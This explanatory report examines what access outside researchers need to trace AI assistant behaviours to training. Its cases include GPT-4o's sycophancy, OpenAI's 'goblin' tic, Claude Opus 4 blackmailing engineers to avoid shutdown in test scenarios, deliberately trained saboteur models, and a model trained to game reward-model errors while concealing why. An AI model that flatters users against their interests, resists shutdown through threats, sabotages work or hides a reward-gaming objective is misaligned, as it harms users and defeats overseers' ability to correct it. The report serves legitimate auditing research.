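# What access outside researchers need to trace an AI assistant's behavior to its training

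## What does it mean to attribute an assistant's behavior to training?

Attribution means showing which part of an assistant's training or deployment caused a behavior, and how much it contributed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI investigated and published an explanation, so the episode is a useful example for examining what attribution requires.

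The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Complaints followed over the weekend. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) described two screenshots. In one, ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for coming off their medication, and in the other, it seemed to reassure someone who had saved a toaster rather than three cows and two cats. On Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

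Outsiders guessed that week at the cause. An OpenAI employee had written that the company launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, obtained leaked prompts from before and after the patch. The old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one warned against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison thought the old prompt was the cause. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The Decoder reported a different theory from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who said that OpenAI had trained the flattery in with human feedback and that it persisted with ChatGPT's memory switched off. The Algorithmic Bridge,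 a newsletter, inferred from Parakhin's remarks that OpenAI had instructed its labelers to reinforce flattery.

Even if a change to the prompt had ended the flattery completely, it would not have confirmed the first theory, because a new instruction can suppress a behavior the model learned in training.

OpenAI explained the sycophancy in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), published on April 29, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer post of May 2 gave a more complicated and more tentative account. The update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up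 and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The post does not include reward weights or results for a version of the model with one of the changes left out.

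Insiders were firmer when they talked to reporters. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's teams analyzed the update, which they called HH, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, but it does not explain how the teams reached that conclusion.

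It also reports that the version OpenAI went back to, a March release known inside the company as GG, was sycophantic too. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it might explain the increase in sycophancy from GG to HH, but it cannot explain why GG was already sycophantic. User approval may have entered training earlier by another route. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices, according to Mint's reprint of the article, *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. An attribution therefore needs a baseline, because the reason the April version flattered users more than the March version may differ from the reason GPT-4o flattered them at all.

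### How developers make an assistant

To make an assistant, developers first train a network to continue text, using an enormous amount of it. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI takes its examples from both people and existing models.

After that, developers train the model to favor some answers over others. Preference optimization makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The usual method among open models, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on pairs of such answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and an update to the weights makes the high-rated answers more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, the program can be the scorer, and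 the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most conversation can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, usually by learning from human or AI preferences.

Developers combine several rewards in training. OpenAI's mix includes whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The last is a user-approval signal, meaning one built from users' reactions, and it needs an unusual reward model. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) points out that a standard reward model learns from pairs of answers, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click concerns a single answer, so OpenAI seems to have trained a model to predict the click.

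*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Meta, based on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. About 0.1 percent of messages get one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance of a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, 0.3 on a safety reward, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the middle weight and 28 percent at the highest, while helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent. The tone became more cheerful. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 and then 2.8 percent, apparently because users tend to leave hearts at the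 end of a conversation.

This is attribution in the full sense, since it identifies a cause and the size of its effect. It was possible because the three versions differed only in one weight. Han and colleagues did not measure whether their models endorsed users' mistakes, so the result concerns tone and is not a finding about sycophancy.

Their weights also show how a new reward can dilute an old one. At the highest setting, helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but the total rose from 1.0 to 1.3, so its share fell from 70 percent to about 54. OpenAI described this general kind of weakening in its primary reward but gave no numbers.

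When a developer makes several training changes at once, it is harder to measure how much each one contributed to a behavior. Suppose, with invented figures, that the primary reward favors an honest answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and that two new signals each favor the flattering answer by 2. The honest answer still wins by 1 if either signal is added alone, but loses by 1 if both are. Each signal therefore looks harmless when tested alone, and removing either one restores the honest answer, so there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them. OpenAI's account fits this pattern. The company tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so the adjustments it called "beneficial" were beneficial on other measures.

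After training, the product adds more layers, including a system prompt and memory. Lambert thought memory consisted of stored facts about the user, the user's custom instructions, a search over past conversations and perhaps recent thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. Before a general release, developers also run A/B tests, giving candidate versions to small groups of users and comparing their reactions. HH had won its A/B test: users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The staff who check ChatGPT's tone by hand said HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Choosing the candidate that users like best can favor flattery even if no reward in training did.

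### Seven possible causes of one answer

During that weekend a user asked, mockingly, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Any of these could have produced the reply:

- Imitation of pretraining text. People are often polite in writing about each other's plans, and a model that learned to continue their writing may be polite in the same way.
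- SFT examples. If the model answers in the fine-tuning set encourage the user, the assistant learns to encourage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) sets the SFT data of several open model families beside their preference data for this reason.
- Preference labels. Annotators may pick the warmer of two answers. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. The push can also lie in the contrast between the two answers, with nothing visibly flattering in the preferred one, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found.
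- User-approval signals, such as thumbs, hearts and choices between two answers in the product.
- Other rewards. A reward for helpfulness may happen to favor encouragement, or a reward that discourages flattery may lose influence.
- The system prompt, for instance an instruction to match the user's tone.
- Memory. A stored note that the user has long dreamed of opening a cafe could tilt the reply.

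Researchers who work with open models disagree about whether sycophancy originates in pretraining, fine-tuning or preference optimization, partly because they treat different behaviors as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate deference, in which the model shifts its answer toward a view the user has stated, from capitulation, in which it drops an answer because the user objects. They found deference in every base model they tested, and capitulation mainly after the later stages of training.

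### What an outsider might ask for

The behavior looks the same to the user whichever of the seven causes produced it. Five kinds of material could help tell the causes apart, and developers hold most of this material for commercial assistants.

| Material | What the outsider would get | Rival causes it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints | Saved copies of the model's weights from successive points in training | Pretraining text; SFT examples; the preference or reinforcement stage as a whole |
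| Reward-model queries | Scores for answers that the outsider submits | Preference labels; user-approval signals; other rewards |
| Training data | The texts, example answers, labels and clicks behind each stage | Pretraining text; SFT examples; preference labels; user-approval signals |
| System prompts | The exact instructions in force on a given date | System prompt |
| Deployment logs | Records of real conversations, with model version, settings and user reactions | System prompt; memory; user-approval signals |

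For the April update, an outsider with the weights of GG and HH could ask both the cereal question under the same system prompt and with memory off. Any difference between their answers would have to come from training. Submitting a blunt reply and a flattering one to each of OpenAI's reward models would then show which of them scored flattery higher. To learn how much each reward counted in training, the outsider would also need the relative weights of the rewards, which are part of the training recipe and appear in none of the five rows.

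### Why the cause matters

Remedies differ by cause, most of all in how much work they take. OpenAI could rewrite its system prompt in an evening. A developer can also change the memory feature without changing the model. If the cause is a bad reward, the developer has to train the model again with that reward weakened or removed. Han and colleagues saw no obvious gaming of the reward at the lower weight they used. If the problem is the preference labels, the developer has to change who labels or what instructions they get. If the habit comes from pretraining, removing the thumbs signal won't remove it, so later training has to counteract it.

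Responsibility also depends on where a behavior came from. A tendency that every base model picks up from human writing is a problem the whole field shares, though a developer is still responsible for releasing a model that has it. A reward for user approval, by contrast, is a developer's choice. Neither finding would show whether the developer intended the resulting behavior. Lambert reported that well-respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose, but he attributed it to a simple error in training and evaluation.

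These distinctions now matter in legal disputes. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). On October 14, eight states sued the company, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reported that OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it keeps strengthening them. In a press release quoted by RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, attributed the behavior to training, alleging "a trained tendency toward agreement". Transcripts can show that ChatGPT agreed with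 its users, but the states would need evidence from inside OpenAI to show that training made it agreeable.

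## What evidence would show that a training signal caused a behavior?

A training signal is anything that pushes a model's behavior in training, such as example answers, preference labels or reward scores. It caused a behavior if the model would have behaved differently without that signal in its training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this definition for whole stages of training. Let Y(1) be a measure of the finished model's behavior, such as the share of its answers that flatter the user, and let Y(0) be the same measure for a model that skipped one stage but otherwise went through the same training. The effect of the stage is Y(1) − Y(0). The same formula works for a single reward or dataset.

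A developer normally trains only one of the two models. Meta's team trained both, varying only the weight on heart reactions. In most cases the model that would produce Y(0) doesn't exist, so someone has to train it or find other evidence to use in its place.

Researchers also need to define "without the signal." If a developer deletes a tenth of the training text, both the content and the amount of the new model's training text change. When Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text about AI from a pretraining corpus in *Alignment Pretraining*, they repeated documents they had kept so that both models trained on the same amount of text.

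A training signal can also reach a model indirectly. Developers often fine-tune a new model on answers that an older one wrote. If a reward taught the older model a habit, those answers can pass it on to the new model, even if the developer has since dropped the reward. An investigator who removes the reward but keeps the old answers measures only the reward's direct effect. To measure the total effect, the investigator also has to replace those answers with new ones from a model that never had the reward.

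Investigators who can't retrain the model usually look for a correlation between the signal and the behavior, or for a mechanism by which the signal could have produced the behavior. Even if they find one, something else may still have produced the behavior. Investigators who can retrain the model can intervene by changing the signal, holding everything else fixed and measuring the behavior again. This directly estimates Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between the behavior with the signal and without it.

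### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but the company investigated it in unusual detail and published the result on April 29, 2026, as *Where the goblins came from*.

The investigation began with word counts. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These figures, from deployment logs, show roughly when the habit grew, but a new release changes many things at once, so the timing alone doesn't identify the cause. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so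 the rise in "goblin" could have been from 4 answers in a million to 11, or from 4 in a thousand to 11.

Goblin mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke down its traffic by "personality", a ChatGPT setting that changes the assistant's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

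That is a very strong correlation, but it doesn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful with language, and OpenAI acknowledged that this partly explained the quirk. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that the personality "drove" two thirds of the mentions, but the logs show only where the mentions occurred.

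OpenAI then looked for a mechanism in its training records. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. It did so in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. Training on those scores could have taught the model to mention goblins.

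Comparing answers to the same task was a good choice, because it rules out the possibility that goblins merely appeared in tasks where scores were high anyway. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and that playfulness may have raised the score. To test the effect of the word alone, researchers would have to replace "goblin" with something plainer and score the answer again. OpenAI did not report such a test. It also did not publish the reward itself, its weight in training, or how much higher the answers that mentioned creatures scored.

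This did not explain the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, so it tested whether the habit had spread. It tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures with and without the prompt, which required outputs from successive points in training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

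The comparison shows that the goblins didn't depend on the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the reward caused them, because OpenAI varied only the prompt. Both sets of samples came from the same training run, so anything else in that run that encouraged goblins would have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have shown whether the reward was responsible, but OpenAI reported no such run.

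Finally, OpenAI searched the SFT data for the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI proposed a feedback loop in which the reward favored a playful style, some playful answers mentioned creatures, and fine-tuning on model-written answers then made the next model more likely to mention them. This is the indirect route described above, and the search shows that it was possible. OpenAI did not say how many examples it found or how many came from models trained with the Nerdy reward, and it did not report results from training the same model without those examples.

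GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Users selecting Nerdy can't explain that increase, so the cause was probably in training. The Nerdy reward, the fine-tuning examples or both could be responsible.

OpenAI's remedies don't separate these possibilities. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, but that setting had produced most of them, so they would have fallen whatever the cause. In training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. If a later model doesn't mention goblins, that will suggest that at least one of these two changes worked, but it won't show which.

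The Nerdy reward is very likely one cause of the goblins. The reward scores supply a mechanism, the habit grew as that mechanism predicts, and the main alternative explanation, the system prompt, can't account for goblins in conversations that didn't use it. How much the reward contributed is unknown. To find out, OpenAI could take a checkpoint from before the personality training and train two copies of it on the same prompts, setting the Nerdy reward's weight to zero for one of them. It would then generate new fine-tuning examples from each copy, finish the training, and count the goblins in ordinary conversations.

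### A cause in pretraining: Anthropic and blackmail

Anthropic has traced a more serious behavior to a different part of training. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96 percent of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* summarizes the investigation, and a longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments.

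Kutasov and colleagues began with three hypotheses about why Claude resorted to blackmail. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behavior. Training for other skills might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, leaving Claude to fall back on what it had learned from pretraining text when a situation was unfamiliar. They now think the gaps are "largely responsible". Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail scenarios the model was working with tools on its own.

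In one experiment, researchers trained a base model on made-up stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it some generic chat training. They trained a baseline model without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved less, although none of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail. With a larger set of documents and stories, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. This intervention shows that text resembling pretraining data can change how the finished assistant behaves.

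Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but their experiment doesn't show where the blackmail came from, because they added good stories without removing the bad ones. Anthropic was more definite in public. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

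Tice and colleagues, half of them at the research group Geodesic, ran the experiment needed to test Anthropic's explanation, but on much smaller models. They pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They then told each version that it was an AI assistant, gave it thousands of written scenarios, and counted how often it picked the worse of two actions.

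The version trained on ordinary text picked the worse action 45 percent of the time. When the team filtered out most discussion of AI, the figure fell to 31 percent. Adding stories and articles about AIs behaving badly raised it from 45 to 51 percent, and adding documents about AIs behaving well lowered it to 9. Ordinary writing about AI therefore accounted for about 14 points in this test, while the documents about AIs behaving well removed 36. A remedy can have a much larger effect than the cause it counteracts, so the large drop in Anthropic's experiment is a poor guide to how much harm science fiction did.

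The team then put all four versions through the same fine-tuning and preference optimization. The model with the good documents kept its advantage, but the model with the extra bad ones ended up better behaved than the model trained on ordinary text. An investigator who had tested only the base models would have been wrong about whether the extra bad documents improved or worsened the final model's behavior. A claim about a deployed assistant therefore has to be tested by comparing models that have completed all their training.

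Anthropic's evidence against the other two hypotheses is weaker. It ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model, and misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. If that training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have gone up. In another experiment, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small model, and the models' behavior kept improving. But the training tasks all targeted harmlessness, so those runs provide little evidence about the second hypothesis, that training for other skills caused the misbehavior.

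Kutasov and colleagues also report that when Anthropic suspects a particular reinforcement-learning task has caused a problem, it now trains with and without that task. So the retraining comparison missing from the goblin investigation is a normal procedure for at least one large developer, though probably at reduced scale.

### Why changes made together have no single share of the blame

Retraining gives a clear answer about one change, but it can give more than one when several changes interact. Suppose someone had trained a model with each combination of the three changes in the GPT-4o update (user feedback, memory and fresh data) and measured how much more sycophantic each model was than the version before the update. The numbers in this example are invented. Feedback alone adds 4 points, memory alone 1, and fresh data alone 1. Feedback and memory together add 10, feedback and data 8,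 and memory and data 2. The full update adds 20.

If the developer adds feedback to the old model, sycophancy rises by 4 points. If the developer removes feedback from the full update, sycophancy falls from 20 points to 2, so feedback seems to account for 18 points. Both are proper comparisons of a model with the signal and a model without it. The first measures the effect of adding feedback by itself, and the second measures how much sycophancy the developer would have avoided by leaving feedback out of the release.

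Neither method gives effects that sum to the 20 points. The effects of adding each change alone sum to 6. The effects of removing each change from the full update are 18 for feedback, 12 for memory and 10 for data, which sum to 40.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, produces shares that sum to the total. Each change's share is the amount it adds when the changes are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

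| Order of adding | Feedback adds | Memory adds | Data adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, memory, data | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Feedback, data, memory | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Memory, feedback, data | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Memory, data, feedback | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Data, feedback, memory | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Data, memory, feedback | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Feedback gets 10 of the 20 points, memory 5.5 and data 4.5. These shares are useful to a court or regulator that needs a consistent rule for dividing responsibility. They are less useful to an engineer who wants to predict what removing feedback would do, because feedback doesn't account for a 10-point difference between any two models in the example. Anyone who says that a signal caused "half" of a behavior should say which calculation they used.

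Filling in the full table also takes a lot of work. Three changes make eight combinations, counting the one with no changes, and ten changes make 1,024. But if the memory change is a product setting that the developer can switch off, four trained models are enough to cover all eight combinations. A developer who wants only the effect of removing each change also needs just four versions: the full update and three that each leave out one change.

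### Cost, chance and smaller substitutes

The cost of a retraining comparison depends on how early in training the suspected cause enters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete figures for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its data and checkpoints as well as its weights. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about 9.

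By the same accounting, post-training cost roughly $440,000, including several runs of each stage to find good settings. Eight versions that share a base model would therefore cost at most about $3.5 million, against $22 million for eight versions trained from the beginning. Testing a suspected reward is thus far cheaper than testing a suspected source of pretraining text. Tice and colleagues spent about 20,000 chip-hours on each of their small models, or $40,000 at the same price, and the largest commercial models are orders of magnitude larger.

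One run of each version may not be enough, because training involves chance. A random seed fixes choices such as the order in which the model sees its examples, and runs with different seeds produce different models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models that differed only in their seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 on a measure of harmfulness. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, but a difference of 0.09 between two single runs could have come from the seed alone.

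Noise also varies widely between setups. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five post-training sequences on three models, with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 on a score for political agreement. A developer therefore has to measure the margin of error for its own model rather than use one from someone else's.

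In the invented example, suppose that sycophancy scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points when only the random seed changes. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The 1-point effects of memory and data would be too small to distinguish from this variation, but the 18-point effect of removing feedback would still be obvious. Training each version with three seeds would reduce the 2.8 to about 1.6, but would take three times as many runs.

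Tice and colleagues could not afford repeat seeds. They varied the wording of their questions instead, which checks the measurement but not the training.

Another design needs less compute because it avoids pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets that went with them, and trained all four pairings with three seeds each. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as answering differently when the same odds appear as a survival rate or a death rate. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did, and the seeds made a smaller difference. They concluded that these biases come mainly from pretraining. Swapping the datasets directly tests the effect of instruction data, but the design tests the effect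 of pretraining less precisely because the base models also differ in size and architecture. The result may also not extend to sycophancy.

Developers can also save money by running the comparison on a smaller model, as Anthropic did. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the training data usually affects small and large models in similar ways, even when the large one used 175 times as much computing power. However, the effects on some much smaller models did not predict the effects on the large one.

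In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on two versions of a dataset. They found that slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, reversed which version gave better results. They solved this by training the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from the small models then matched the ranking from larger, carefully tuned ones almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.95.

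That method ranks datasets by how well a model predicts text. It does not establish that a small model will pick up the same conversational habits as a large one, and a model that training has barely changed may not have any habits to measure. If a small run reproduces the behavior, that is good evidence that the signal can cause it, but a failure to reproduce it is weaker evidence that the signal can't, because the behavior may need a more capable model.

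Finally, an investigator can estimate the effect of a training stage without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues calculate how much each update changed the weights and how that change carried through the rest of training. They checked their estimates against models they had retrained with a stage skipped. For a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the stage. For a model that classified photographs of faces, it was between 0.55 and 0.84.

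The possible error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage being studied, so the method suits rewards applied late in training much better than pretraining text. It also adds up the effects of individual updates, so it can miss interactions like the one between feedback and memory. Zhang and colleagues consider its use on large models an open question. The method also needs a record of the settings and the state of training throughout the run, which only the developer could have for a commercial assistant. Without those records, an investigator might be able to reconstruct an approximate path from the major checkpoints.

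## How much do outsiders learn from the released model alone?

Most outside researchers have only black-box access to a commercial assistant, which means they can send prompts and read answers but can't see the model's weights, internal states, checkpoints or training records. They can measure a behavior well and rule out some causes, but they can rarely tell which training signal was responsible.

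### Measuring a behavior from outside

To measure sycophancy, a researcher sends an assistant many prompts that invite flattery and counts how often it flatters. Rarer behaviors require more prompts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" at the usual 5 percent significance level, an outsider would need about 2,400 answers from each version if the word went from 4 in a thousand answers to 11 in a thousand. If it went from 4 in a million to 11 in a million, they would need about 2.4 million from each. Only someone with the developer's logs is likely to notice a habit that rare.

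Testers can quickly find misbehavior that occurs more often. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations with the other two were hard to spot among thousands. But the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide their behavior, and the auditor didn't have to work out how they had acquired it.

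Sycophancy can be harder to spot. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI investigator try to identify each model's behavior. One behavior was deferring to users who are wrong. The investigator identified it in 17 of 64 attempts with an ordinary chat interface, and in 41 with summaries of longer, automated test conversations. It also mistook a different behavior, growing more peppy as a conversation goes on, for sycophancy.

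Researchers can also run the same prompts on two dated versions of a model to estimate when a habit appeared. When the developer offers an API, an interface for programmers, they can often write the system prompt themselves and leave memory out. If the API serves the same weights as the product, a habit that persists under those conditions doesn't depend on the developer's prompt or on stored facts about the user. An outsider could use this method to test a theory like Willison's, that a leaked system prompt explained GPT-4o's flattery.

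However, the old version has to remain available, and OpenAI withdrew the April update within days. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that developers may also change a model without announcing it. An outsider may then be testing a different model from the one that caused the complaints. The paper proposes "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behavior to the exact model and settings that produced it.

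### Same behavior, different training

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models the hidden behaviors in two ways. They trained half of them on example conversations in which the assistant displayed the behavior, and the other half on documents describing fictional tests in which evaluators had observed it. Both methods worked, so a tester who finds that one of these models defers to mistaken users can't tell whether it learned by imitating deferential answers or by reading about an assistant that defers.

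Sending more prompts gives the tester a more precise estimate of the released model's behavior, Y(1), but no information about Y(0), how the model would have behaved without the suspected training signal.

Different kinds of training can still leave different traces. The models trained on documents were more likely to admit their hidden behavior, even after further training against admitting it. In another case, Sheshadri and colleagues had trained a model to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the investigator had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the users it invented claimed to be from Anthropic, which revealed what its training conversations looked like.

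To interpret such a trace, an outsider has to know what kind of training produces it. Meta's chatbots said "bye" more often when heart reactions counted for more in training. If another company's assistant began to say goodbye more often, a researcher might reasonably suspect a similar reward, but only because Han and colleagues had published this finding. The change might still have another cause.

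### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic tested whether investigators could find the cause of a behavior as well as the behavior itself. In a blind game, one group of researchers trained a model in secret and four teams investigated it.

The first group started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the model on generated documents that presented these errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and new errors that the researchers introduced during testing. The behaviors had in common only that reward models supposedly rewarded them, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. They called this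 "RM-sycophancy", meaning sycophancy toward the reward model rather than the user. The researchers also trained the model never to reveal the reason for its behavior.

Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth had only API access, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. After the teams had done an open-ended investigation, Anthropic gave each of them one of the 52 behaviors and asked them to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

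All three teams with weights and data succeeded once they found the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. On the fastest team, one researcher found this data in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The team gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features this activated, and found one that responded to passages about reward-model errors.

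VentureBeat reported that the fourth team failed "despite extensive efforts". Anthropic's summary lists three tactics that need neither weights nor training data, but doesn't say which teams used them. One was to chat with the model and catalogue its many odd answers. Another was to ask it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. The third was to write the beginning of a supposedly hidden scratchpad and let the model continue. The model sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models. Conversation alone could produce a strong clue to the cause, but a correct answer also required the list of 52 errors.

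### Did the weights or the data matter?

People often contrast black-box access with white-box access, but they define white-box access differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues use "white-box" for tools that read or change a model's internal states. The difference matters here because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them it needed.

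Anthropic's follow-up work suggests that the training data mattered more than the model's weights. The researchers used the prompt that had worked with the sparse autoencoder to search the training data for text with a similar meaning. This search found the documents equally well and didn't require the weights.

The weights were more useful for explaining a particular answer. When the researchers searched the training data for text resembling an omelette recipe with chocolate, they found only more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features related to reward-model errors were active. The researchers switched these features on and off and established that the features caused the model to add chocolate. This experiment shows how the finished model produces the behavior and suggests where in training it came from, but it doesn't compare the model with one that never saw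 the documents.

The game is weak evidence about how much access matters in general. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, the chance that it would be the team with only an API was one in four. Skill may have mattered too. A reader who had applied to join the fourth team commented on the LessWrong version of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, doubting that the team's members were as good as professional jailbreakers. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

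The planted objective also made the training data unusually informative. Anthropic cautions that a real problem may not have a small set of documents that fully explains it. One of the researchers explained on LessWrong that the documents used to plant the objective may also have made it easier to extract through conversation. When given an empty prompt, the model revealed information about the reward-model errors in 2.4 percent of its outputs. An outsider who sent 100 empty prompts would therefore have had about a 91 percent chance of seeing this information at least once. The researcher expected that the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been part of pretraining.

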